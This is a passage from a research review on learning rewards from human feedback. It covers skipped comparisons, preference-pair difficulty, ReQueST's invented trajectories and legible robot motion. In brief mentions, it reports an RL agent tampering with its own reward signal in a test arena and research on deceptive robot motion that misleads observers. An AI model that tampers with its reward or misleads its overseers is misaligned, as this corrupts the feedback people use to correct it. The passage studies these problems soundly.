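In another test, the researchers trained a simulated walker from their own answers, with 100 questions in each of three runs per method. They answered 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's. Their answers agreed with the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for OPRL, and the resulting walkers scored 421 and 266. On the same task, the scripted teacher had answered 47% of CLARIFY's questions but only 16% of OPRL's. The researchers answered many more of OPRL's questions than the teacher did, and got a third of those answers wrong.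 The difference depends partly on the teacher's threshold, but it suggests that people don't reliably skip questions they can't judge. The researchers also had instructions listing what the true reward measured, in order of priority, so other people might have made more mistakes.

### Difficult pairs for language models

Research on language models also divides preference pairs into easy and difficult ones, but difficult usually means hard for a model to learn. The labels may not even come from people, as in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose labels come from ratings by language models. Many of these studies use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model, aiming to make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely.

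Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of a dataset and tested how well they predicted the preferences in the other half. They classed the pairs that the models predicted worst as difficult. Different training runs learned the pairs in much the same order, so the difficulty was not specific to one run. Across four models, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The researchers then trained models on only the easier half of UltraFeedback and compared their replies with GPT-4 Turbo's on a standard test. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 15.5% to 25.3% for one with 8 billion.

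Wrong labels do not seem to be the main cause of the decline. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not stop it, and treating every label as only 60% reliable barely changed the results. Larger models could also use harder pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, so a filter tuned to a small model would discard pairs that a larger one could learn from.

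Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, report almost the opposite. They used an already aligned model to estimate how much better the preferred reply was in each pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Models trained on these pairs beat models trained on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. The loss that Gao and colleagues measured rises as this gap shrinks, so both teams ranked pairs by nearly the same quantity, but Gao's team discarded the most difficult pairs while Qi's team kept only those. The teams used different models to measure difficulty, and partly different data and tests, any of which might explain the disagreement.

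Neither ranking isolates near ties, because the most difficult pairs in both are those where the model favors the rejected reply, which makes its estimated gap negative. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct measure, the difference between the two replies' ratings. In UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset, the ratings differed by less than 1 in about half the pairs. When the researchers trained models on 5,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, DPO did best with the largest differences and worst with the smallest. They point out that DPO can make both replies less likely when the two are almost the same.

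Pang and colleagues ran DPO on the clearer pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred reply in each of the 7,387 close pairs, those with a difference below 0.5. This worked better than DPO alone on three benchmarks. A plausible reason is that comparing two good replies teaches the model little, but either one is worth imitating.

These studies selected from pairs that already had labels. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead looked at which pairs are worth sending to an annotator. They used Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers determine the weights in a reward model. If two replies differ by d in a single feature, one answer contributes

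d² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability, under the choice formula, that the annotator prefers the first reply. Suppose the feature has a weight of 1, so that d is also the difference in reward. A difference of 0.2 contributes only 0.01, because the replies are almost the same. A difference of 6 contributes 0.09, because the answer is nearly certain in advance. The maximum, about 0.44, comes at a difference of 2.4, where annotators pick the better reply about 92% of the time. Moderately separated pairs therefore teach the most.

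Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models. The two rules that used this formula led to the most efficient learning and the least variation between runs. They did better than the rule that chose pairs closest to 50/50 and the rule that chose pairs with the largest predicted differences. However, an existing reward model supplied the answers, so the experiment did not test whether people could judge the chosen pairs.

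When replies differ in many features, the formula may even favor pairs that people find hard to compare. If one reply is much better in some respects and much worse in others, these differences can cancel out in the total reward, so p is close to 1/2 even though the features differ greatly. An answer then counts as highly informative, but large tradeoffs like these made phone plans hard to compare in Shubatt and Yang's experiment.

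### Ties and unseen differences

Suppose the household robot's owner skips two questions because the two clips in each look the same. One is the near tie between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, where the rewards differ by only 0.2. In the other, the speeds are equal, but in one clip the robot cracks a plate behind the bowls, which lowers the reward by 20.

Let t be the probability, before the question, that a pair is a tie. Let a be the chance that the owner skips a tie and b the chance that the owner skips an unseen difference. After a skip, the probability of a tie is

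P(tie | skip) = ta / (ta + (1 − t)b)

If a and b are equal, this is just t, and the skip hasn't helped the robot tell the two cases apart. If they differ, the robot has to know by how much, and it can't work that out from the skips alone, because many combinations of t, a and b could produce the same number of skips. Detecting the crack with its own sensors doesn't solve the problem either, because the owner may have seen the crack and not minded, or may never have seen it.

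The difference between a tie and an unseen problem matters even if unseen problems are rare. Suppose the owner skips 100 pairs and the robot later chooses the worse option in half of them. The total loss is 10 if all 100 are ties with a difference of 0.2, but about 60 if five of them include a cracked plate that the owner did not see. The robot records the same 100 skips in both cases.

The effect of a skip on the robot's learning depends on how its designers treat skipped pairs. If the robot drops the pair, it remains as uncertain about cracked plates as before. If it counts the clips as equal, as LiRE normally does, it will learn that cracks don't matter. CLARIFY's ambiguity loss draws the cracked and intact clips together, and the robot then asks fewer questions about such pairs. Mu and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough encoder, minimizing this loss places the clips in every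 answered pair farther apart than those in any skipped pair. The proof applies whatever the reason for the skips. Their simulations could not reveal the problem because the scripted teacher skipped only pairs that were nearly tied.

Asking again won't help if the owner still can't see behind the bowls. Angluin and colleagues assume in their theory that a repeated question always gets the same answer. They also define a strict standard of success that requires the finished program to be right even about the cases people declined to label. To meet it, the program can propose a complete rule to a source that never makes mistakes and receive a counterexample whenever the rule is wrong. The household robot has no such source, at least while the bowls block the owner's view.

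A developer could instead show some of the skipped pairs again from a better angle, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm. With a camera on the other side of the table, the owner would probably still skip the question about 4.9 and 5.1, but would see the crack and could say whether it mattered.

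## Keeping invented behavior realistic

CLARIFY draws its questions from recorded behavior, so if no recording shows a robot dropping a plate, none of its questions can be about dropped plates. A developer could let the robot drop a few, but that would cause the damage the questions are meant to prevent. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) illustrates it with a robot driving into a ditch and an agent sending an embarrassing email to its user's boss. One way to avoid the problem is to invent the behavior and have a person judge it before it happens.

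A learner can also learn faster from invented questions than from recorded ones. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares a learner that picks examples from a fixed pool with one that can make up any example. When the task is to find a line that divides a plane in two, the pool learner's error shrinks only polynomially with the number of labels, while the inventing learner's error can shrink exponentially, for example by half with each label. The theory assumes correct labels, though, which Lang and Baum did not get when they asked people about invented digits.

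*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) returned to invented questions and added a penalty that keeps them close to behavior that could occur in the environment. The method is called ReQueST, for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization.

### How ReQueST invents a clip

ReQueST starts from recordings of the environment, which need not show anyone doing the task well. The developer uses them to train a generative model with two parts. One part estimates how likely each starting state is. The other, a forward dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and the action. For a trajectory with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and actions a₀, a₁ and so on, the two parts together give

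log p(trajectory) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This formula has no term for how often anyone has taken such actions before, so a reckless movement does not in itself make a trajectory less probable. A trajectory is less probable if it starts somewhere unfamiliar, or if the results of an action differ from what the dynamics model predicts.

The person labels each step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the method converts the labels into rewards. ReQueST then searches for new trajectories to show the person. Calculating exactly how much an answer would improve the robot's behavior would take too much computation, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler objectives, each written J, and run a separate search for each.

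With the uncertainty objective, the search looks for trajectories on which the networks' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues used the same idea to choose among recorded clips. The objective fails when all the networks' predictions are wrong in the same way, because then they don't differ.

The high-reward objective is better at exposing mistakes that the networks share. Here J is the total reward the networks predict, so the clip shows what the system would do if it acted on what it has learned so far. If the household robot has learned that speed is good but nothing about breakage, this search might produce a clip of it flinging plates into the sink, and the owner can label the clip unsafe before the robot does this.

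The low-reward objective reverses the sign and produces the behavior with the lowest predicted reward. Some of this behavior will be dangerous, which gives the reward model examples of failure that ordinary recordings seldom contain. Some will be harmless, but the networks wrongly score it low. Finally, the novelty objective favors trajectories far from anything the person has labeled, so the search keeps finding new behavior even when the networks' uncertainty is low.

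The person labels the new clips, the networks train on the labels, and the search starts again. The agent acts in the real environment only after this process ends. It then plans by using the learned models to simulate many sequences of actions. It picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first few actions, and plans again.

### Setting the realism constraint

A search that maximized J alone would often end in nonsense, because neural networks tend to disagree most about inputs unlike anything they have seen. ReQueST therefore maximizes

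J(trajectory) + λ log p(trajectory)

where λ is a number, zero or greater, that the developer chooses. Since log p is lower for less likely trajectories, a larger λ penalizes unlikely ones more heavily.

Suppose the household robot's search produced the three clips below. The last three columns give their total scores under different values of λ.

| Invented clip | J | log p | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
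|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reach for a plate | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Awkward reach over a stack of bowls | 0.9 | −6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| Plate sinks through the table | 1.5 | −30 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −13.5 |

With no constraint, the robot asks about the plate that sinks through the table. With λ at 0.5, it asks about an ordinary reach, which it already understands fairly well. It asks about the awkward reach only if λ is between 0.025 and 0.175. That range depends on the sizes of J and log p, which differ between environments, so a value that works for a kitchen robot can't be used to infer the right value for a car.

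The developer can require full feasibility by making λ infinite. The search then varies only the actions, and the dynamics model predicts what follows. The model could have generated every resulting clip, although the actions may still be very unusual.

### Which λ worked best

Reddy and colleagues varied λ in three settings, and the best value differed in each. An intermediate value worked best for images of handwritten digits. In a simple navigation task, where the agent moves around a flat area with a goal and a region to avoid, the best value was 0. In Car Racing, a video game seen from above, requiring full feasibility worked best.

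The pattern depends on how much the environment changed between training and testing. The generative model learns from the training environment, so the penalty keeps questions close to what happens there. In navigation, the test put the agent in states that the training data rarely covered, and only the unconstrained search reached them. In Car Racing, clips that obeyed the learned dynamics were already close to what the car would meet, so there was little to gain by departing from those dynamics. For digits, which fell in between, it helped to depart somewhat from the training images but not to ignore them.

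The navigation result is weak evidence against realism. Reddy and colleagues built that task as a sanity check, with a gap between training and test that favored λ = 0. When they made the training and test environments the same, ReQueST's advantage over the simpler methods disappeared. A state in the task is also just a position on a plane, so even a physically impossible trajectory that jumps from corner to corner consists of ordinary positions that are easy to label. A jumbled video frame would be harder to label.

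On the same task, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognize all of the unsafe states, while agents trained by the baseline methods had a failure rate of 75%. The baselines depended on behavior from the training environment, which seldom reached the dangerous region, whereas ReQueST could invent behavior that did. This is good evidence that invented questions can teach a system about dangers it has never met, if someone labels them correctly.

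In these experiments, a computer program simulated the users, labeling each step from the true reward or, in Car Racing, from a reward model that stood in for it. The experiments therefore measured one problem with unrealistic questions, wasted labels on states that would never come up in the test, but not how often a person would misunderstand such clips. If people make more mistakes as clips get stranger, the best λ with human evaluators may be higher than these experiments suggest, though the results can't be used to estimate how much higher.

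When the researchers looked at the Car Racing clips themselves, they found the invented trajectories incomprehensible even at high finite values of λ. This observation is closer to a measurement of human confusion than anything in the paper's results, and it suggests that full feasibility may be necessary with video for reasons unrelated to test scores.

Choosing λ by experiment, as Reddy and colleagues did, also requires a test environment and a known reward. A developer who uses ReQueST because real mistakes are dangerous has neither, so they must guess how much future situations will differ from the recordings.

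### Contractors in a three-dimensional arena

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and used a harder environment. The agent sees a small arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, and the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks in the arena encodes the reward sent to the agent, so an agent that bumps into the blocks corrupts its own reward signal. This is a small model of a system tampering with the mechanism that trains it.

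Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to cover as much ground as possible without falling or touching the blocks. Their 160 hours of play produced about 15,000 trajectories for training the dynamics model. For the feedback, contractors drew 700 reward sketches in about ten hours. Each sketch is a curve over a 50-frame clip. The curve rises as the agent nears an apple and drops to the minimum as soon as the agent gets close to a hazard.

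The first 500 clips came from random actions in the learned simulator. For the other 200, the researchers searched for clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward. They used neither the uncertainty nor the novelty objective, and they searched only over actions, so every clip was fully feasible according to the dynamics model. The experiment therefore tests whether people can label such clips at all, but does not measure how much realism to give up.

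At the cliff edge, training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in its best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. But the standard agent learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. An agent that moved at random averaged one and fell off in about half of its episodes.

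In the arenas with blocks, the standard algorithm learned to push the blocks apart and barely ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It touched the blocks more often than its counterpart fell off the edge, because the blocks stood close to the apples in the smaller arenas.

In a separate run, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor had made an unsafe mistake, retrained the simulator, and collected new sketches. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. The contractors marked everything near the edge as bad, so clips that only approached the edge were enough to teach the agent to avoid it. Rahtz and colleagues note that this won't work when there is no intermediate state between safe and unsafe. For example, a robot can safely hold a porcelain cup over a stone floor until its gripper opens. They suggest training the dynamics model on plastic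 cups and hoping that it generalizes.

### Blurry clips and uneven labels

The learned simulator was good enough for this task, but its images were far from clear. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and in long clips the scene sometimes became a jumble of colors. If the blocks were out of sight when a clip began, the dynamics model put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers changed the starting positions to keep the blocks in view. A clip with a misplaced block can look natural, and even when a person correctly labels what it shows, it gives a false picture of the arena.

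People's sketches also varied, partly from carelessness, but Rahtz and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the difficulty of judging distances to apples consistently, which the poor picture made worse. They trained a small reward model, looked for the sketches it fit worst, and corrected those that contained errors, repeating the process until they found no more problems. The results thus describe human feedback after a good deal of cleaning. This kind of check is good at finding labels that clash with the rest, but it would miss an error shared by every contractor, such as misreading a blurry shape in the same way.

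Contractors were told to sketch 0 when a clip was too blurry to follow, the same value they used when no apple was in view. If the picture became too blurry as the agent neared the edge, the contractor would give it the same score as a blank wall. This records the contractor's uncertainty as a judgment about the behavior, as LiRE does when it counts skipped pairs as ties. The instruction did little visible damage here, probably because the edge is large and appears in many clear clips. It would be riskier with a hazard that appears only briefly and only where the simulator is weak.

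The researchers found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out sketches was a poor guide to how well the agent would perform. They believe one reason is that clips from random actions and from searches for extreme rewards don't represent the states an agent visits once it is competent. They ended up choosing the reward model's training settings by watching how agents performed in the "real" arena, which a developer with a dangerous real environment could not do.

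Rahtz and colleagues also assume that a person can recognize an unsafe state, or at least a wider set of states that includes it. They consider this reasonable for present tasks but expect it to fail for some kinds of tampering, which may be harmful precisely because people can't recognize them. The block experiment does not test that case, because a red block in an arena is easy to recognize.

### Later tests with people

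Few studies have tested invented trajectories with human evaluators. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to comparisons, so a person would judge two whole trajectories instead of labeling every step. The method saves imagined trajectories that the planner has already generated and picks the pairs with the highest information gain. It needed far fewer trials in the environment than a method without a dynamics model. But the labels again came from a program that made no mistakes and skipped near ties, and Liu and colleagues left a user study to future work.

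Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ran ReQueST in Car Racing with a real person giving the labels. They explain that a simulated user is awkward in this game because the reward function scores real game states, and an invented frame doesn't correspond to one. The 2019 researchers got around this by using the stand-in reward model, which they had trained on many real demonstrations. Such a model can be unreliable on frames unlike the ones it learned from, so full feasibility may have succeeded in Car Racing partly because of the stand-in's limits rather than anything about people.

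Kazantzidis and colleagues compared ReQueST's clips with clips that a person made by driving around inside the learned simulator, exploring freely and deliberately visiting unsafe places. The person took about five minutes to make ten imagined drives. ReQueST's search needed more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips behind one of its best models. Agents trained on the person's clips scored higher at every number of labels, though the difference between the best agents was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). The cars did not differ significantly in how often they ended up on the grass.

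The person's clips were also more varied, with an average diversity score of 25.6 against 14.4 for ReQueST. This is a little surprising, since novelty is one of ReQueST's objectives. Someone who understands the task seems to be good at finding interesting situations, and can stop driving into places where the picture makes no sense. However, ReQueST reached a few kinds of state that the driver never visited. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent need not prioritize. They might equally be situations that no person would think to try, where an automatic search is most useful. The researchers suggest running a few rounds of search after the reward model has learned from the person's clips.

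Even clips made by a person driving the car were not easy to judge. Two people reviewed the same 600 pairs of these clips, and both skipped 172 of them (29%). Some of those pairs contained hallucinations, which are artifacts of the imperfect simulator, while others were ambiguous or called for a skip under the study's rules. Among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on only 2% of those with at least one unsafe clip, compared with 23% of those with two safe clips. Thus people who could see what was happening usually recognized danger, at least when the danger was grass. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the simulator hallucinated more and people had to skip more pairs.

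Neither this team nor Rahtz and colleagues tested different values of λ with human evaluators, so it is still unknown how human accuracy changes as clips become less realistic.

### What a likely clip leaves out

The penalty in ReQueST uses a single number, the probability of a trajectory under past data, and is meant to keep questions both understandable and relevant to what the system will encounter. Probability is related to both qualities but is a poor measure of either.

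A probable clip can be hard to judge. The plate that cracks behind the stack of bowls is physically possible and may be common in the robot's recordings, but the owner can't see it crack. Similarly, Wei and colleagues generated digits that looked like real handwriting, but the people who labeled them disagreed about what they were. Conversely, a clip of a plate sinking through a table has a probability close to zero, but anyone can see that something is wrong.

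How a person judges an impossible clip depends on the question. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which one path reaches the goal in seven steps and another gets there in three by passing through a wall. A person who is asked which path is better at the task may well choose the shorter one. That answer is quick and confident, but it teaches the system to look for flaws in its simulator. If asked which path is more physically realistic, the person will probably choose the longer one, and *RENEW* uses this kind of answer to repair the dynamics model. In mazes of four sizes, the pretrained models predicted between 84% and 88% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 answers about the transitions where the model was least certain, they predicted between 94% and 97% correctly. A program with access to the true maze supplied the answers, so whether people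 would do as well is untested.

Relying on those pretrained models also weakens the penalty. ReQueST uses its model's estimate of a trajectory's probability, not the true probability, and learned models are least accurate where data are sparse. If no recording shows what happens when the robot's arm hits the wall, the model may assign a fairly high probability to the arm going through. A larger λ doesn't help, because even full feasibility means only that a clip is consistent with the model. The search may also favor such errors, because it picks the highest-scoring trajectory from many and an overestimated probability raises the score.

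Relevance raises a different difficulty. It concerns the environment where the system will work, but log p describes the one where the data was collected. Suppose the household robot's search finds a clip in which a child walks up to the table while the robot is carrying knives, with J = 0.9. If this happened in one of every 100,000 recorded clips, log p is −11.5, and with λ = 0.1 the clip scores −0.25. An ordinary reach scores 0, so the robot won't ask about the clip with the child. In a home with a toddler, the scene might occur in one clip in 100, which would raise its score to 0.44, higher than for any of the three clips in the table. The robot needs the probability for the home where it will work, but it has only the one from the recorded clips.

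Real systems have such gaps too. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. Even events central to a task can be rare in natural-looking data. Of the first 500 random clips that Rahtz and colleagues generated, only about ten showed the agent eating an apple. When the researchers replaced the sketches with simple labels marking good, unsafe and neutral moments, the agents had almost nothing to learn from and ate barely one apple each.

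The probability also does not reflect harm. Two equally rare clips receive the same penalty whether the worst outcome is a chipped cup or an injured child. A developer could split the penalty into two terms: the chance that the evaluator understands the clip, and how often the situation will arise in use, weighted by the harm a mistake would do. The search could then keep the knife clip and drop a blurry clip of an ordinary reach, while the present rule may do the opposite. The developer would have to estimate the first term from tests of what people can follow and the second from knowledge of the homes where the robot will work, rather than from the training recordings.

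## Making behavior easy for an observer to read

A developer can also help an evaluator understand a clip by changing how the robot moves. Roboticists worked out how to do this for a different purpose, to help people and robots work side by side. If a person and a robot are clearing a table together, the person needs to see early which glass the robot is reaching for so they can pick up a different one.

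In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that legibility and predictability are separate properties that often conflict. Legible motion lets an observer work out the goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Roboticists had often assumed that a robot's intentions would be clear as long as it moved the way people expected.

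Suppose the household robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two glasses that stand close together. An observer who knows the goal will expect its hand to go straight there. But for much of the way, a straight path to either glass looks almost the same, so an observer who doesn't know the goal has to wait to see which glass it is. If the hand first swings out to the right, the goal becomes clear sooner, although the path is longer and less expected. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People write more clearly for others than they do in a diary, and a friend who opened the diary would expect the messier handwriting.

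### How an observer infers a goal

In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, people expect a robot to be efficient. A cost function C assigns each path a number, such as its length, and the path's predictability is exp(−C). The path to the goal with the lowest C is therefore the most predictable.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason in the other direction, from the movement so far to where it is going. The model gives each possible goal G the probability

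P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G))

where P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand. The expression in the inner brackets is the size of the detour, or how much more the robot will have spent on reaching G by this route than it needed to. The observer favors the goal for which the detour is smallest. The probabilities of all the goals on the observer's list add up to 1.

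The legibility score follows the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t), for example the time remaining, is larger at the beginning, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early. The 2025 paper *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* still uses this formula.

For example, suppose the two glasses stand 20 cm apart and 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, which starts in line with the midpoint between them. Every 10 cm of movement adds a penalty of 1. One path goes straight to the right-hand glass. The other bends outward and is 15 cm to the right of center at the halfway point. The table shows the probability that the model gives to the right-hand glass when the hand has covered a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the forward distance. The legibility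 scores use only these three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1.

| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 54% | 61% |
| Halfway | 61% | 76% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 73% | 81% |
| Legibility | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Length | 41 cm | 46 cm |
| Predictability | 0.016 | 0.010 |

At the halfway point, the hand is about 21 cm from the right glass on either path. But it is 25 cm from the left glass on the straight path and 32 cm on the bent one, so the bent path makes the left glass a less plausible target.

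### The optimizer and its trust region

Dragan and Srinivasa find a legible path by starting from the most predictable one and adjusting it repeatedly. At each step, a program calculates how a small shift at each point would change the legibility score, then moves the path in the direction that raises the score. The resulting paths are exaggerated, like the movements animators use to make a character's intentions clear, although the program contains no instruction to exaggerate. The path swings wider when the objects are closer together. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three objects, the straight path is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest that it was reaching for a neighboring object.

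In Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the cost is based on the square of the hand's speed. With two objects, a wider swing then always raises the score, so nothing limits how wide the optimizer makes it. The formula only compares how much of a detour the path would be for each goal on the list. A hand far off to the right therefore still counts as overwhelming evidence for the right glass, even though a person watching might conclude that the robot is broken.

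Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the search to a trust region, the set of paths whose cost C is at most β. The optimizer works as before until the path reaches this limit, then removes from each step the part that would raise the cost further. This has the same effect as subtracting a multiple of C from the legibility score, which penalizes paths for surprising the observer. ReQueST similarly penalizes improbable clips, but for departing from the recorded environment.

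### What observers understood

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested whether legibility and predictability conflict for real observers. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simple dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored more for answering correctly sooner and nothing for a wrong answer. They averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random times. Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected, and they rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, and the difference in ratings did not hold for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each gave a different answer.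 One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the other object.

A second experiment tested the trust region. Each of 297 people watched a dot follow either the straight path or one of six legible paths, with β doubling from 10 to 320. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the average score was highest at 40. Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to drop beyond that point, but it did not drop significantly. Most people who saw the widest swings stopped the video near the beginning, before the path became strange, so the score could not reflect any later confusion.

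The researchers then showed 90 other people the whole first half of a path and asked them to identify the goal and rate their confidence. Both accuracy and confidence were higher at β = 40 than for the straight path or at β = 320, and the effect on confidence was statistically significant. People who saw the widest swing were also much more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither object. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) wrote that leaving the trust region causes confusion and a loss of confidence. That fairly describes the follow-up, but not the larger experiment on its own.

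The best β depends on the scene, the cost function and the observer, so a developer has to find it by testing. For instance, people seemed less tolerant of odd movements from a human than from a dot or a robot, so β would need to be smaller for a human.

Legible motion also takes longer. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) studied people who shared control of a robot with its software. When the robot's movements showed its guess about their goal, users put in 27% less effort, apparently because they could see that the guess was right and hand over control sooner. But the average task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. In a study of physical teamwork, Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* found that legible motion led to better collaboration than predictable motion. The difference was smaller than the one between predictable motion and ordinary motion planned only to reach the goal without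 a collision.

### Viewpoints and crowded tables

The original score assumes an observer who can see the robot's exact position. But an observer at the robot's side sees a swing to the right as movement toward or away from them, which is hard to notice. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa instead computed the score from the path as it appears in the observer's flat field of view. To an observer at the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher, so the optimizer exaggerates the path upward.

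With a simulated robot arm, people identified the goal correctly 20% of the time when the researchers planned the motion for an all-seeing observer, and 44% of the time when they planned it for the actual viewpoint. If there were two possible goals, as in the paper's other tests, both rates were below the 50% expected from random guessing. A rate of 20% would then mean that the motion was misleading people, not just leaving them unsure, and adding more viewers would not correct this systematic error.

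Nikolaidis and colleagues also worked out how the robot should move when something blocks the observer's view. Nothing it does out of sight can change what the observer infers, so the optimizer exaggerates only the visible parts of the motion and sends the robot straight through the hidden part. This is sensible for conveying a goal, but it also means the household robot could crack a plate behind the bowls while its movements remain perfectly legible.

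Other researchers dispute that exaggerated curves are the clearest movements, even when people can see them well. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had 30 people sit near a real robot as it reached for one of ten cups in a row of fifteen. The participants kept a pointer aimed at the cup they thought the robot was reaching for. They settled on the right cup soonest when the robot's hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup throughout. Curved paths with a pointing hand came second. Paths that changed the robot's joint angles least came last; they are efficient for the robot but hard for a person to follow. Curves may have lost their advantage because, on a crowded table, swinging away from one cup means swinging toward another.

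In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, sometimes with instructions to make their choice as clear as possible through movement alone. When instructed to do so, participants hardly exaggerated their movements, but they moved more slowly (750 milliseconds instead of 650), opened their hands earlier in the movement, and often changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above.

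The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot and had 30 people guess its target from videos. A correct guess scored the fraction of the video the person had watched, and a wrong guess scored 1, so lower scores were better. The average was 0.53 with no cues and 0.63 with exaggeration alone, so exaggeration made the motion harder to read. With all four cues, including exaggeration, the average was 0.44. Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the flat video and the single direction of exaggeration partly caused the poor result for exaggeration, which would fit the results on viewpoint. They also report that Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, found simple and straight movements to be as expressive as the optimized ones on some robots.

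Together, the experiments support the distinction between legible and predictable motion better than they support any particular way of moving. The formula uses only a cost function, while people also look at where the hand is pointing and how it is about to grip.

### Reading a goal and judging it

Legible motion helps an evaluator see sooner what a robot is about to do. If the robot is about to take a glass that its owner is still drinking from, the owner can notice earlier and object. This suggests that people would be better at catching a robot's mistakes when its movements are legible.

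In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a colored shape into the hole of the same color, and pushed the arm onto a better course whenever they thought it necessary. Depending on the group, the arm moved legibly, predictably or in a way that hid its goal, and would have succeeded without correction in 25% or 75% of the attempts. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people told failures from successes. With only ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

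The robot's track record affected people's corrections in a way the researchers did not expect. People failed to correct 11% of the poor robot's mistakes but only 3% of the good robot's. They also needlessly corrected 10% of the good robot's successful attempts, compared with 2% of the poor robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. If so, the clips a person has already seen affect how reliably they judge the next one, even when the motion is clear.

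This task was also easy to judge, because everyone knew which hole was correct. In general, an evaluator has to decide whether the goal is a good one. The legibility score doesn't help with that, because G* is whatever goal the robot has, including the wrong bottle in the pharmacy example.

The formula also assumes that the true goal is on the observer's list. Suppose the robot is reaching past the right glass for its owner's phone. The formula divides 100% between the two glasses, and an owner who is thinking only of glasses will probably also conclude that the robot wants the right glass. In Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up, people considered that the robot might be heading for neither object, but mainly when its path was very strange. A trust region limits how strange the path can be, so people have less reason to consider other goals. That helps when the list is complete, but it could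 hide a goal that nobody has thought of.

The score also covers only one movement in one scene. A robot that reaches for glasses very clearly may still do something dangerous when a child runs up to the table. Even in the same scene, the owner might approve the bent path, and the robot might then take the straight one in daily use to save time. The two paths can differ in how close they come to obstacles. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to a scene, the legible path passed much closer to it than the predictable path did, because this made it clearer which object the robot was after.

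Finally, the method helps the observer only if the robot uses it to show its real goal. Dragan's thesis extends the same mathematics to deceptive motion, which leads the observer to infer the wrong goal. A developer who relies on legible behavior therefore has to test whether misleading behavior can look just as clear. Researchers have built such a test into a training method for language models.

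### Prover-verifier games

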